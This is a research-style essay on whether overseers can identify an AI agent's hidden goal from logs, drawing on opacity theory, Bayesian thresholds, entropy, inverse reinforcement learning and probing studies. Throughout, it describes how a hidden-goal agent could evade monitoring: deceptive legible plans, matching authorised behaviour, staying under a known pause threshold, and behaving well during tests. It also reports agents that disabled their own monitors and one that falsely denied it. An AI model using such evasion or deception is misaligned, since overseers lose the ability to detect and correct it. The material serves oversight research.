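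Control theorists face a similar problem when they design a controller to protect a secret. Cui and colleagues, in their work on intruders who eavesdrop on a controller's decisions, compare three assumptions about what the intruder knows:

| What the intruder knows about the controller's policy | Can a designer always find a suitable controller if one exists? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, for finite systems |
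| The decisions it has issued so far | Yes, by their method |
| The whole policy in advance | Unsolved in general for almost 20 years |

The last case is hard because the intruder's estimate depends on the policy the designer is still choosing. When the controller blocks an event to protect one secret run, it may also remove the cover for another. If the intruder sees every event the controller sees, overhearing the decisions is equivalent to knowing the policy in advance, and the method solves that case too.

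These difficulties help an overseer. To hide its goal from someone who knows its policy, an agent has to account for how it would have behaved with other goals, not just find one ambiguous log. But the overseer has this advantage only if they know how the agent behaves when it has the authorised goal.

### Plans that are legible for a false goal

A robot can use the same methods to make an observer confident of the wrong goal, just by putting a decoy in place of the true goal when it calculates legibility. Yammanuru and colleagues tested this with possible goals that lay in opposite directions. Halfway along the route, the observer was nearly certain that the robot was heading for the decoy, and it didn't switch to the true goal until around step 30 of 40. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati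 (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent can use a model of what a person believes either to explain itself or to deceive.

Some researchers distinguish deception that shows something false from deception that only hides the truth. Chakraborti and colleagues call the first "dissimulation" and the second "simulation", while Yammanuru and colleagues use the words the other way round.

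A legible plan is evidence of a goal only if agents with other goals would be less likely to follow it. Suppose that 90% of authorised backup agents run a visible "verify" step before each transfer, compared with 10% of agents with a hidden goal. If each goal starts with a probability of 50%, seeing the step raises the probability of the authorised goal to 90%. But if agents with the hidden goal learn to run the step as often as authorised agents do, the probability stays at 50%. The log looks the same in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from it whether agents with the hidden goal have learned to run the step.

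The formulas of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Persiani and Hellström are vulnerable to this because they assume that the agent is trying to reach its goal efficiently. An agent that is willing to take a detour can exploit that assumption. The definition by Kulkarni and colleagues makes no assumption about the agent's motives. If the final estimate contains no state in which the credentials have left the company, then they haven't left, whatever the agent wanted the overseer to believe. This guarantee holds only if the model is complete, and it covers only what the agent has done, not what it would do next.

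An agent with the authorised goal can give stronger evidence of it by doing something that would make the hidden goal harder or impossible to achieve. For example, it could permanently give up its access to the credentials before starting the backup. An agent that wanted to steal them could do the same, but it would then have to abandon the theft.

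## Measuring partial knowledge of a goal

A hidden goal counts as opaque if the log is also consistent with at least one run that doesn't reach it, however improbable that run is. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two runs produce the same observations. The run that reaches the secret state has a 99% probability, and the one that avoids it has 1%. The secret is opaque, but an observer who guessed that the agent had reached the secret state would be right 99% of the time.

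Few overseers would wait for certainty before pausing an agent. To act on less, they need to know how probable the hidden goal is.

### Evidence that never becomes proof

In a variant of the backup agent example, the coarser log still leaves out destinations but also records whether each archive is large. An agent with the hidden goal keeps collecting extra files, so its archive is large in 90% of rounds. An authorised agent's archive is large in 10% of rounds, for ordinary reasons such as a busy week. Either agent can produce any sequence of large and ordinary archives, so the hidden goal is still opaque.

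Before seeing the log, the overseer gives the hidden goal a probability of 1% (the prior), or odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, each large archive multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each ordinary archive divides them by 9. After three large archives, the odds are 729 to 99, a probability of about 88%.

| Large archives in a row | Probability of the hidden goal | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
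|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 98.5% | 0.11 |

The same result holds in a group of 10,000 agents, of which 100 have the hidden goal. About 73 of those 100 will produce three large archives in their first three rounds, and so will about 10 of the 9,900 authorised agents. If an overseer stopped all 83, about 88% of them would have the hidden goal.

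If the hidden agent continues this way, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Ten typical rounds, with nine large archives and one ordinary one, would give odds of more than 400,000 to 1. The overseer has then identified the goal for practical purposes, although it stays hidden for ever by the logical definition.

### Bounding disclosure and bounding belief

A yes-or-no test for opacity gives no measure of how opaque a system is, as *Current-state opacity formulations in probabilistic finite automata* (2014) points out before introducing three probabilistic versions. Yin's 2026 overview describes two common approaches. One limits how often the observer becomes certain, and the other limits how confident the observer can ever be:

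```
disclosure bound:  P(the run produces a log that fits only secret runs) ≤ θ

belief bound:      after every possible log,
                   P(the system is in a secret state | log) ≤ λ
```

In the archive-size example, no log fits only the hidden goal, so the probability of disclosure is zero and the agent meets the first bound for any θ. But a long enough series of large archives raises the overseer's belief in that goal above any λ below 100%, so the agent fails the second bound for every such λ. A system that meets a belief bound below 100% always has zero probability of disclosure, because disclosure would make the overseer certain and break the bound.

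In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probability of each possible next state. Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder (2014), in *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes*, define the disclosure of such a system as the highest probability of revealing the secret under any policy, as if the agent were helping the observer. An algorithm can compute this value in time polynomial in the size of the model if the agent sees the full state, but no algorithm can compute it for every system if the agent sees only part of the state.

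The definition needs two changes before an overseer can use it. First, it should measure how often the log exposes an agent that has the hidden goal. Suppose the log captures the destinations of a random 30% of outside transfers, and the prior probability of theft is 1%. The probability that a run is a theft and the log proves it is then only 0.3%. Even a log that exposed every theft would score just 1%, because thefts are rare. Among agents that have the goal, the log exposes 30%. Second, the overseer needs the lowest value over all policies that complete the theft, rather than the highest, because a thief will choose the policy least likely to expose it.

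*Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) argues for the belief bound because it applies at every moment. A measure that averages over time can look satisfactory even if the observer is briefly very confident, and that brief period may be long enough for an intruder to exploit or for an overseer to stop a theft.

### Why belief bounds are hard to check

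To follow one agent, the overseer only has to apply Bayes' rule after each log entry. It is much harder to find out in advance whether any possible log would take the belief past λ.

The logical test has only finitely many state estimates to check. A belief assigns a probability to every state, so infinitely many beliefs are possible. Two logs that lead to the same state estimate can lead to different beliefs, and longer logs can keep producing new beliefs. A search may therefore never cover every case.

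Yin traces the difficulty to a known undecidable problem about probabilistic automata, which accept each string of symbols with some probability. No algorithm can determine, for every such automaton, whether any string has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. In the opacity problem, the log corresponds to the string, and the observer's belief in the secret corresponds to the acceptance probability. The problem can still be easy for particular systems, such as the archive-size log, where the belief depends only on how many more large archives than ordinary ones the overseer has seen.

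Ahmadi and colleagues avoid the search by looking for a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every belief. The number must be negative for all the starting beliefs and positive for all beliefs that break the bound, and no action or observation may increase it. If such a function exists, the belief can never break the bound. This proves to a security engineer that the secret is safe, and it would prove to an overseer that no log, however long, could give the required confidence. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the bound can be broken, because the method tries only certain kinds of function.

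The problem is also easier if the agent's goal never changes. *Probabilistic system opacity in discrete event systems* (2018) considers a user who picks one of several hidden Markov models (random processes whose states can't be observed directly) and wants to conceal the choice. It gives conditions under which an intruder's confidence about the choice stays below a threshold that can be computed beforehand. These conditions can be checked in polynomial time.

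For example, suppose the hidden backup agent produces large archives 90% of the time for only two rounds and then matches the authorised rate exactly. Later rounds don't change the odds, so the overseer's belief never rises above 45%. If the agent never matches the authorised rate, this limit doesn't apply.

### Entropy and the observer's error rate

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no secret with probability p, it is:

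```
h(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)
```

The entropy is zero when the observer is certain either way and reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. The last column of the archive table gives this value for each log. Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty about the secret Z that remains after the observer sees the log Y, with each log weighted by its probability. *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) uses conditional entropy as its measure of opacity. The information leaked by the log is the entropy of Z before the observation minus the conditional entropy.

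Fano's inequality connects this measure to mistakes. If an observer guesses a secret with m possible values and is wrong with probability P_E, then:

```
h(P_E) + P_E × log2(m − 1) ≥ H(Z | Y)
```

For a yes-or-no secret the second term is zero, which leaves h(P_E) ≥ H(Z | Y). If half a bit of uncertainty remains, any method of guessing will be wrong at least 11% of the time. The simplified version in the 2025 paper doesn't work in this case because it divides by log(m − 1), which is zero when m = 2.

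Conditional entropy gives both a lower limit on an observer's error rate, which is useful to whoever is hiding the secret, and an upper limit, which an overseer wants. An observer who always picks the most probable answer has an error rate of at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so if the conditional entropy is half a bit, the observer is wrong at most 25% of the time.

A low error rate can be misleading when the secret is rare. In the archive example, the overseer starts with 0.081 bits of uncertainty, and seeing the first archive reduces this to 0.056 on average, a fall of nearly a third. But the most probable answer is "authorised" whether that archive is large or ordinary, so the overseer's error rate stays at 1%, and it misclassifies all the agents with the hidden goal and no others.

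Averaging also hides the logs that matter most. An ordinary first archive lowers the uncertainty to 0.013 bits, while a large one raises it to 0.41 bits. An overseer who treated that rise as a failure of the log would miss the first useful warning.

### Agents that maximise an observer's uncertainty

Both papers on Markov decision processes ask how well an agent can hide a secret while still doing its job. The observer knows the system and the agent's policy but sees only noisy sensor readings. The agent's problem is:

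```
choose a policy that maximises  H(Z | Y)
subject to                      expected total reward ≥ ζ
```

Standard planning methods maximise a sum of rewards, one for each step. Entropy isn't such a sum, because a later reading can change what an earlier one reveals. The researchers instead calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the probability of each series of readings, and therefore the entropy. They then adjust the policy gradually, giving reward more weight whenever it falls below the minimum. Since the number of possible series grows exponentially with their length, they can estimate the change in entropy from a sample.

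The 2025 paper uses a small example to show that an agent with memory can hide better than one without. The agent starts at a junction and has two steps. At each step it can wait or leave. If it leaves, it moves at random to the left or right room and stays there. The secret is whether it ends in the left room. Each room has a sensor that detects the agent with probability one half at each step it is there.

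The best plan is to wait once and then leave, so that the sensor has only one chance to detect the agent. Half the time the observer learns which room the agent is in. Otherwise the two rooms are equally likely, so the observer's uncertainty averages 0.5 bits. An agent without memory can't follow this plan, because it must use the same probabilities at the junction on both steps. Sometimes it leaves at once and gives the sensor two chances, and sometimes it never leaves. By the paper's formula, it can create at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty.

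AI agents usually keep a record of their earlier steps. An overseer who models an agent as responding only to its current state may therefore overestimate how much the log would reveal.

The larger experiments used a robot on a grid, which had to earn a total reward of at least 0.3:

| Secret | Year | Chance that a sensor detects the robot | Uncertainty reached (bits) | Maximum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
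| Whether the last cell is secret | 2024 | 90% | 0.930 | 1 |
| Which of four corners it started in | 2024 | 90% | 0.329 | 2 |
| Whether the last cell is secret | 2025 | 70% | 0.888 | 1 |
| Which of three cells it started in | 2025 | 70% | 1.01 | 1.58 |

In the 2024 grid, the robot hid its final position very well. By Fano's inequality, even an observer who knew its policy would misidentify that position at least 34% of the time. The robot hid its starting corner poorly, because routes from different corners set off different sensors. An observer who chose the most probable corner would be wrong at most 16% of the time. The robot hid its starting cell better in the 2025 grid, but the change in sensors may not be the only reason, because the layout and the number of starting cells also changed.

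For comparison, Shi and colleagues tested a standard method that rewards an agent for acting randomly. With that method, uncertainty about the last cell in the 2024 grid stayed below 0.4 bits, and beyond a certain level of randomness the robot earned too little reward. In a 2025 test where the secret was the agent's progress through a task, the observer guessed wrongly 38.4% of the time against the new method and about 20% against the random one. The successful robots moved between the ranges of different sensors to confuse the observer.

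These results show what an agent can achieve, which may be less than the best possible. The algorithm stops at a policy that no small change would improve, but a very different policy might hide the secret better.

### Reversing the objective

The 2024 paper notes that the same methods can minimise opacity, and so maximise transparency. Udupa and Fu had a simulated robot maximise transparency at a power plant, which it needed to reach for maintenance with at least a given probability. They measured how often the observer could be certain whether the robot had visited both a data centre and a control centre.

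| Required probability of finishing the task | Best probability of a transparent run |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 |

When the robot had to finish the task almost every time, it was transparent in only about one run in eight, even though it was trying to be. An unclear log therefore doesn't necessarily come from an agent that is hiding its goal.

Both transparency and conditional entropy treat certainty that the secret is false the same as certainty that it is true. A company could therefore improve its score by making honest agents easier to clear, without catching any more thieves.

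Minimising entropy over the agent's policies makes sense only if the agent cooperates. An agent with a hidden goal would be maximising it. The overseer can't choose that agent's policy but can choose the log, so the problem becomes:

```
choose the log that minimises
    the highest H(Z | Y) that any policy can reach
    while the agent still does its work
```

The published methods address the inner part of the problem, finding the policy that best hides the secret. An overseer could run them for each feasible log and compare the results. Udupa and Fu similarly varied the sensors around a robot trying to stay opaque. With the original sensors, the robot could keep its secret in 68% of runs. Removing one sensor raised this to 80%, and widening a drone's patrol lowered it to 62%.

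### Priors, costs and thresholds

An overseer who has estimated the probability that an agent has a hidden goal still has to decide when to act. If F is the loss from pausing an honest agent and L is the loss from failing to pause a thief, pausing is worthwhile when that probability exceeds F / (F + L).

| Loss from a theft, compared with a needless pause | Pause above | Large archives in a row needed |
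|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 3 |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 2 |
| 19 times as large | 5% | 1 |

The same log can therefore justify a pause at a bank but not at a company whose files are nearly worthless. The logical definitions don't distinguish between these cases, because both overseers lack certainty.

The result depends just as much on the prior. Three large archives raise the probability to 42% from a prior of 0.1%, to 88% from 1%, and to 99% from 10%. An insurer can estimate a prior from past claims, but an overseer of a new AI model has no comparable record. The meaning of the 1% also matters. If it means that one copy of the agent in a hundred has been tampered with, the overseer needs separate evidence for each copy. If it means a 1% chance that training gave every copy the hidden goal, the overseer can combine their logs, and three large archives from three different copies count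 as much as three from one.

Finally, the rates of 90% and 10% have to be right, and an agent that knows the overseer's threshold can make them wrong. Suppose the overseer pauses agents above 50%. A hidden agent could send two large archives and then alternate between ordinary and large ones. The calculated probability would never exceed 45%, even after 100 rounds with 51 large archives. Yet 51 is far too many for an authorised agent and far too few for a hidden agent that follows the assumed rates. Either would produce aَ total that extreme less than once in a billion billion attempts. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the overseer has listed, so the overseer should also check whether any of them fits the log well.

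## Whether behaviour can identify an AI agent's goal

In October 2026, OpenAI described two coding jobs in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. One agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Another removed its monitor to match a program it was copying from and then falsely denied removing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI knew what the agents had done but had no "satisfying explanation" for it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company was considering whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

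OpenAI had diagnosed the acts but not the goal. An overseer of the backup agent doesn't face this problem, because the model contains exactly two goals and specifies what an agent with either of them would do. Nobody has such a model of an agent that learned its behaviour in training. An overseer of a trained agent may have left its true goal off the list of candidates, and may be wrong about how an agent with a given goal would act.

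### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number, and usually assumes that the agent collects as much reward as it can. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified "degeneracy" as the main difficulty, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

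Suppose a backup agent can send archives to the company's server, a partner's server or an outside address, and the log records every transfer. The agent always chooses the company's server. All three of these reward functions fit:

| Company's server | Partner's server | Outside address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent with the last of these goals would send the archives outside as soon as the company's server went down. Even with a complete log, the overseer can't tell whether the agent has this goal, because the agent has never faced the choice that would distinguish it from the others. This differs from opacity, which arises when the observer misses some of what the agent does.

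Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions fit. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if:

```
(Pπ − Pa) (I − γPπ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0     for every action a
```

Pπ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, and Pa gives them when it takes action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore means the agent could never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Each inequality rules out some reward functions, but a whole region of them usually remains.

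That region always contains the function that assigns every state a reward of zero, because every behaviour is optimal under it. It also contains every rescaled version of the true rewards. Amin and Singh consider these ambiguities superficial. Doubling all the rewards, for example, changes no decision in any environment. The ambiguity between the second and third rows of the table is real, because those two agents would behave differently if the company's server failed.

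### The same behaviour from opposite goals

The theorem assumes that the agent is optimal, which neither people nor language models are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

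Here are two explanations of one theft:

```
stealing +1, not stealing −1;   planner picks the highest reward   ->  steals
stealing −1, not stealing +1;   planner picks the lowest reward    ->  steals
```

An agent that steals may want to steal and be good at getting what it wants, or it may want not to steal but always do the opposite of what it wants. Observing the agent in more environments cannot show which explanation is right, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves every choice the same. A third explanation is that the agent has no goal, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.

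Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second one, however absurd it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as short as the original. The explanation without a goal is among the shortest, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour and this one contains hardly anything else. A sensible account of a person, with preferences and a set of human biases, is longer. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term they cannot define exactly.

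They conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be derived from observation. Researchers who study legible plans make one such assumption, that a robot takes an efficient route.

Armstrong and Mindermann write about human preferences, but their argument also applies to AI agents. It is less clear how much this should worry an overseer. The two agents above behave identically in every situation, so an overseer who only wants to stop thefts can treat them the same way. The difference matters when an agent's planner changes but its reward doesn't. Suppose an agent has had access to credentials for a year and has never taken them. It may have no interest in them, or it may want them but plan too poorly to get them. If the company then gives the agent better tools or more time to reason, an agent that wants the credentials may begin to steal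 them.

### Experiments that the observer chooses

Amin and Singh offer a solution to the first problem but not the second. They let the observer choose a series of environments and see the agent's optimal policy in each. If the observer can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, they can recover the reward function, up to the choice of units, in a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

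An observer can use gambles to measure how much an agent values an outcome with only a few choices. Suppose the observer knows that the agent ranks the company's server highest and the outside address lowest, and scores them 1 and 0. The observer then offers a choice between the partner's server for certain and an even chance of either of the other two. If the agent takes the partner's server, that server's value is at least 0.5, and the next gamble offers a 75% chance of the company's server and a 25% chance of the outside address. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices fix the value to within about a thousandth.

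Amin and Singh prove that when an observer can choose only from certain environments, repeatedly picking the one expected to give the most information is close to the best strategy. The later *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same setting, in which the observer can't question an expert about particular states but can choose where the expert acts next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that some randomness in the agent can help. They study agents rewarded partly for varying their actions. Such an agent takes better actions more often, so the frequencies give the observer information about how much better those actions are. To identify the reward, the observer needs to see the agent act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

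Control theorists have found a similar advantage for active observers. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems with Active Intruder* (Partovi, Jung and Lin, 2020) considers an intruder that can feed inputs to a system as well as watch its outputs. The example system is current-state opaque to a passive observer, who sees some of the outputs and none of the inputs. An active intruder can choose inputs that bring the system to either state 2 or the secret state, 3, and then apply one more input. If the output is "a", the system must be in state 3. Some of this advantage comes from knowing the inputs rather than choosing them. Partovi and colleagues call a system reactive current-state opaque if no choice of inputs exposes the secret, and check for this with an observer automaton that tracks inputs and outputs together.

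The same approach works on the backup agent. If the log omits destinations, the agent's hidden goal stays opaque for ever. But suppose the company blocks all connections to outside addresses for one round and the log records failed transfers. An authorised agent's transfer still succeeds, while the transfer by an agent with the hidden goal fails, which exposes the goal and keeps the credentials inside the company.

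A patient agent could notice the block and wait. Amin and Singh exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent acts optimally in each environment taken separately. An agent that expected the results to determine what it would be allowed to do later would have a reason to choose differently during the tests. Its behaviour in each experiment would then be misleading, because it would be choosing what was best over the whole series.

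According to ABC News, OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. One informative test would be a coding task in which removing the monitor made the job harder. An agent that was only overzealous about finishing the job would leave the monitor alone, while one that wanted to escape monitoring might remove it anyway. Removing the monitor would therefore be strong evidence against overzealousness as the explanation. Leaving it in place would be weaker evidence, because an agent that recognised the test might do that whatever its goal.

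### Predicting what an agent will do in new conditions

An overseer may not need to identify an agent's goal if past behaviour is enough to predict future behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much can be predicted this way under assumptions favourable to the observer. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, the agent always takes the action it expects to work best, and its expectations are accurate in the conditions the observer has seen. But the observer doesn't know the agent's model of how the world works, which determines what the agent expects under other conditions.

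In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure affects the disease, and 40% of patients have it at a particular level. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on all the data so far and disagree about these patients. Working through their equations gives these success rates:

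| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients so far, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with the second would give them treatment 0. No one can tell from the AI's record which model it has.

The record still narrows the possibilities. For a choice between two treatments with no further information about the patient, the bound is:

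```
smallest advantage the AI could see in treatment 1
    =  P(condition and success, under treatment 1)
     + P(condition and failure, under treatment 0)
     − 1
```

The "condition" is the blood pressure that the second drug produces. In the example, the smallest possible advantage is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, and the largest is 0.8, so the AI could favour either treatment. The answer might have been different if the condition had been more common. If 90% of earlier patients had had this blood pressure and the two probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.7, the smallest possible advantage would have been 0.5, and the observer could have been sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

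If the condition had hardly ever occurred, both probabilities would be close to zero and the bound would be close to −1, which is uninformative. Similarly, an overseer who has almost always seen an agent work with its monitor on has little basis for predicting what it will do with the monitor off.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose aim only resembles the intended one. Suppose the observer knows only that, of the patients who meet the hospital's measure of success, the AI counts at least 90% as successes. The advantage of treatment 1 could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The same is true if the observer knows that conditions will change but not how, so no record of behaviour, however long, rules out any decision.

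An agent's behaviour can't answer some questions about its intentions, even under generous assumptions. Bellot and colleagues define an AI as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's outcome would be the same had they belonged to a different group. Any record of behaviour is consistent with an AI that intends to be fair in this sense. The record does, however, limit how much harm the AI could believe its decisions cause.

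These results are compatible with those of Amin and Singh, because their observer can create whatever conditions it needs. Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments tighten the bounds, which is a reason to test an agent in conditions as close as possible to the ones that matter.

### Choosing from a list of goals

In *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024) called it an open problem to recognise an opaque agent's intentions by observation alone, and were uncertain whether a solution was feasible. Most practical methods avoid this problem by giving the observer a short list of possible goals. The task then becomes goal recognition, which current methods can do well.

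*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an older method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must contain. The models were given a formal description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan, but no examples to learn from. They scored each goal and returned the most likely one, or several if there was a tie. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The older method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have appeared so far.

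These are the average accuracies over four planning domains, among them stacking blocks and delivering packages:

| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

The early lead of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, is partly an effect of the scoring, because the model named about five goals on average when it saw 10% of the actions, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly improved when it saw the whole plan. Gusmão and colleagues say this is because it relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the table is a poor guide to what its best models can do now.

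The landmark method's 99% result shows that goal recognition can be nearly solved when the list of candidate goals includes the true one and the agent's actions are observed accurately. Neither condition is safe to assume for an agent that may be hiding something. If the true goal isn't on the list, the method still returns whichever listed goal fits best.

Other methods try to infer what an agent believes as well as what it wants. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, which might be shops or cafés. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. A neural network receives ten of a pedestrian's earlier walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It infers preferences from the earlier walks and false beliefs from how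 the recent walks differ from them. It then uses these inferences and the current walk to predict the destination. It did better than networks that were given only the current walk or were not trained on beliefs and preferences.

Doering and colleagues acknowledge that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. Their network can select one combination because it was trained on simulated pedestrians whose mental states the researchers had set, and because the list of places is fixed. They also assume that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, and note that adversarial routes would break the link between intention and behaviour.

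The simulation's assumption that preferences are fixed also matters. If someone stops going to a café, they may think it has closed or may no longer like coffee, but the simulation allows only the first explanation. An overseer faces the same ambiguity when an agent stops probing for credentials after the company installs a new monitor. The agent may have lost the goal, or it may believe it would be caught.

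### Goals and beliefs inside the agent

Failures are also ambiguous, because an agent that fails at a task may have a different goal, misunderstand its surroundings or lack the necessary skill. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these possibilities by combining behavioural tests with readings from inside the model. They point out that Amin and Singh's guarantee is unlikely to hold for language-model agents, since it requires perfectly optimal behaviour that carries over to every new environment.

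Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid as text, showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes. The agent made more mistakes on larger and more complicated grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. So far, it behaved like an agent that had the goal of reaching the square but sometimes made navigation errors.

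The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An overseer who listed the agent's possible goals from its instructions would have had no reason to include picking up keys.

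To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict what is in each cell from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The better kind of probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but its predictions of walls were imprecise. Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the map built from the probe's predictions.

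This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid and not from a different goal. The evidence isn't strong, however, because the agent had only four possible moves, often with more than one good choice, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the recovered map, compared with about 87% on the real one, so the real grid still explained its behaviour better. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single cell. When they allowed for several likely positions, more moves fit the recovered maps than the real grid, although more moves will always fit under a looser test.

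A follow-up study, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how well the same model acts on the information it has. Over 3,194 decisions in 200 runs, the researchers used probes to estimate what the agent believed about its position, the key and the door. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. They could then calculate:

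```
belief–action gap  =  expected value of the best available action
                    − expected value of the action taken
```

Both values come from the agent's estimated beliefs, so an agent that is mistaken but consistent has a gap of zero. The average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. But the beliefs the probes recovered were less certain after reasoning than before. The agent seemed to use its information better without having a clearer picture of the grid. In three cases the researchers examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

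The estimated values are the weakest part of this calculation. In unfamiliar states, they predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may come from misjudging the agent's goals. But even an overseer who could read an agent's beliefs perfectly would need to know how reliably the agent acts on them.

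### Searching for the target itself

These studies partly test the proposal to look inside an agent for information about its target. This information would be especially useful in a case like OpenAI's, where two explanations fit the same behaviour but might correspond to different computations.

In most grids, the probes recovered the goal square more than 90% of the time, though they often marked neighbouring cells as well. But the researchers had told the agent where the goal was, and had trained the probes on thousands of examples labelled with the right answer. An overseer looking for a hidden goal has no such examples, and may not know what kind of thing to look for.

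Finding information about an outcome inside an agent also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing that outcome. The probes recovered the walls too, which the agent wasn't trying to reach. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy, at least when it can fully observe that environment. The proof doesn't establish how the agent uses the model. For example, an agent needs to know how credentials are stolen whether its goal is to protect them or to steal them.

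A better test is to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes with it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced an agent's activations with those from a grid where the goal was elsewhere, its moves changed only if the replacement was made in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Okcu and colleagues likewise had little control over an agent's choice when they edited its activations, but giving it the written reasoning from another decision usually changed the choice to match. For now, researchers can read some task information from inside a small model far more easily than they can show that it drives what the model does.

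### Whether there is a goal to find

All of this assumes that an agent has a goal, whether or not anyone can identify it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that goals and beliefs are useful descriptions of behaviour. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes, and it doesn't depend on what goes on in the bear's head.

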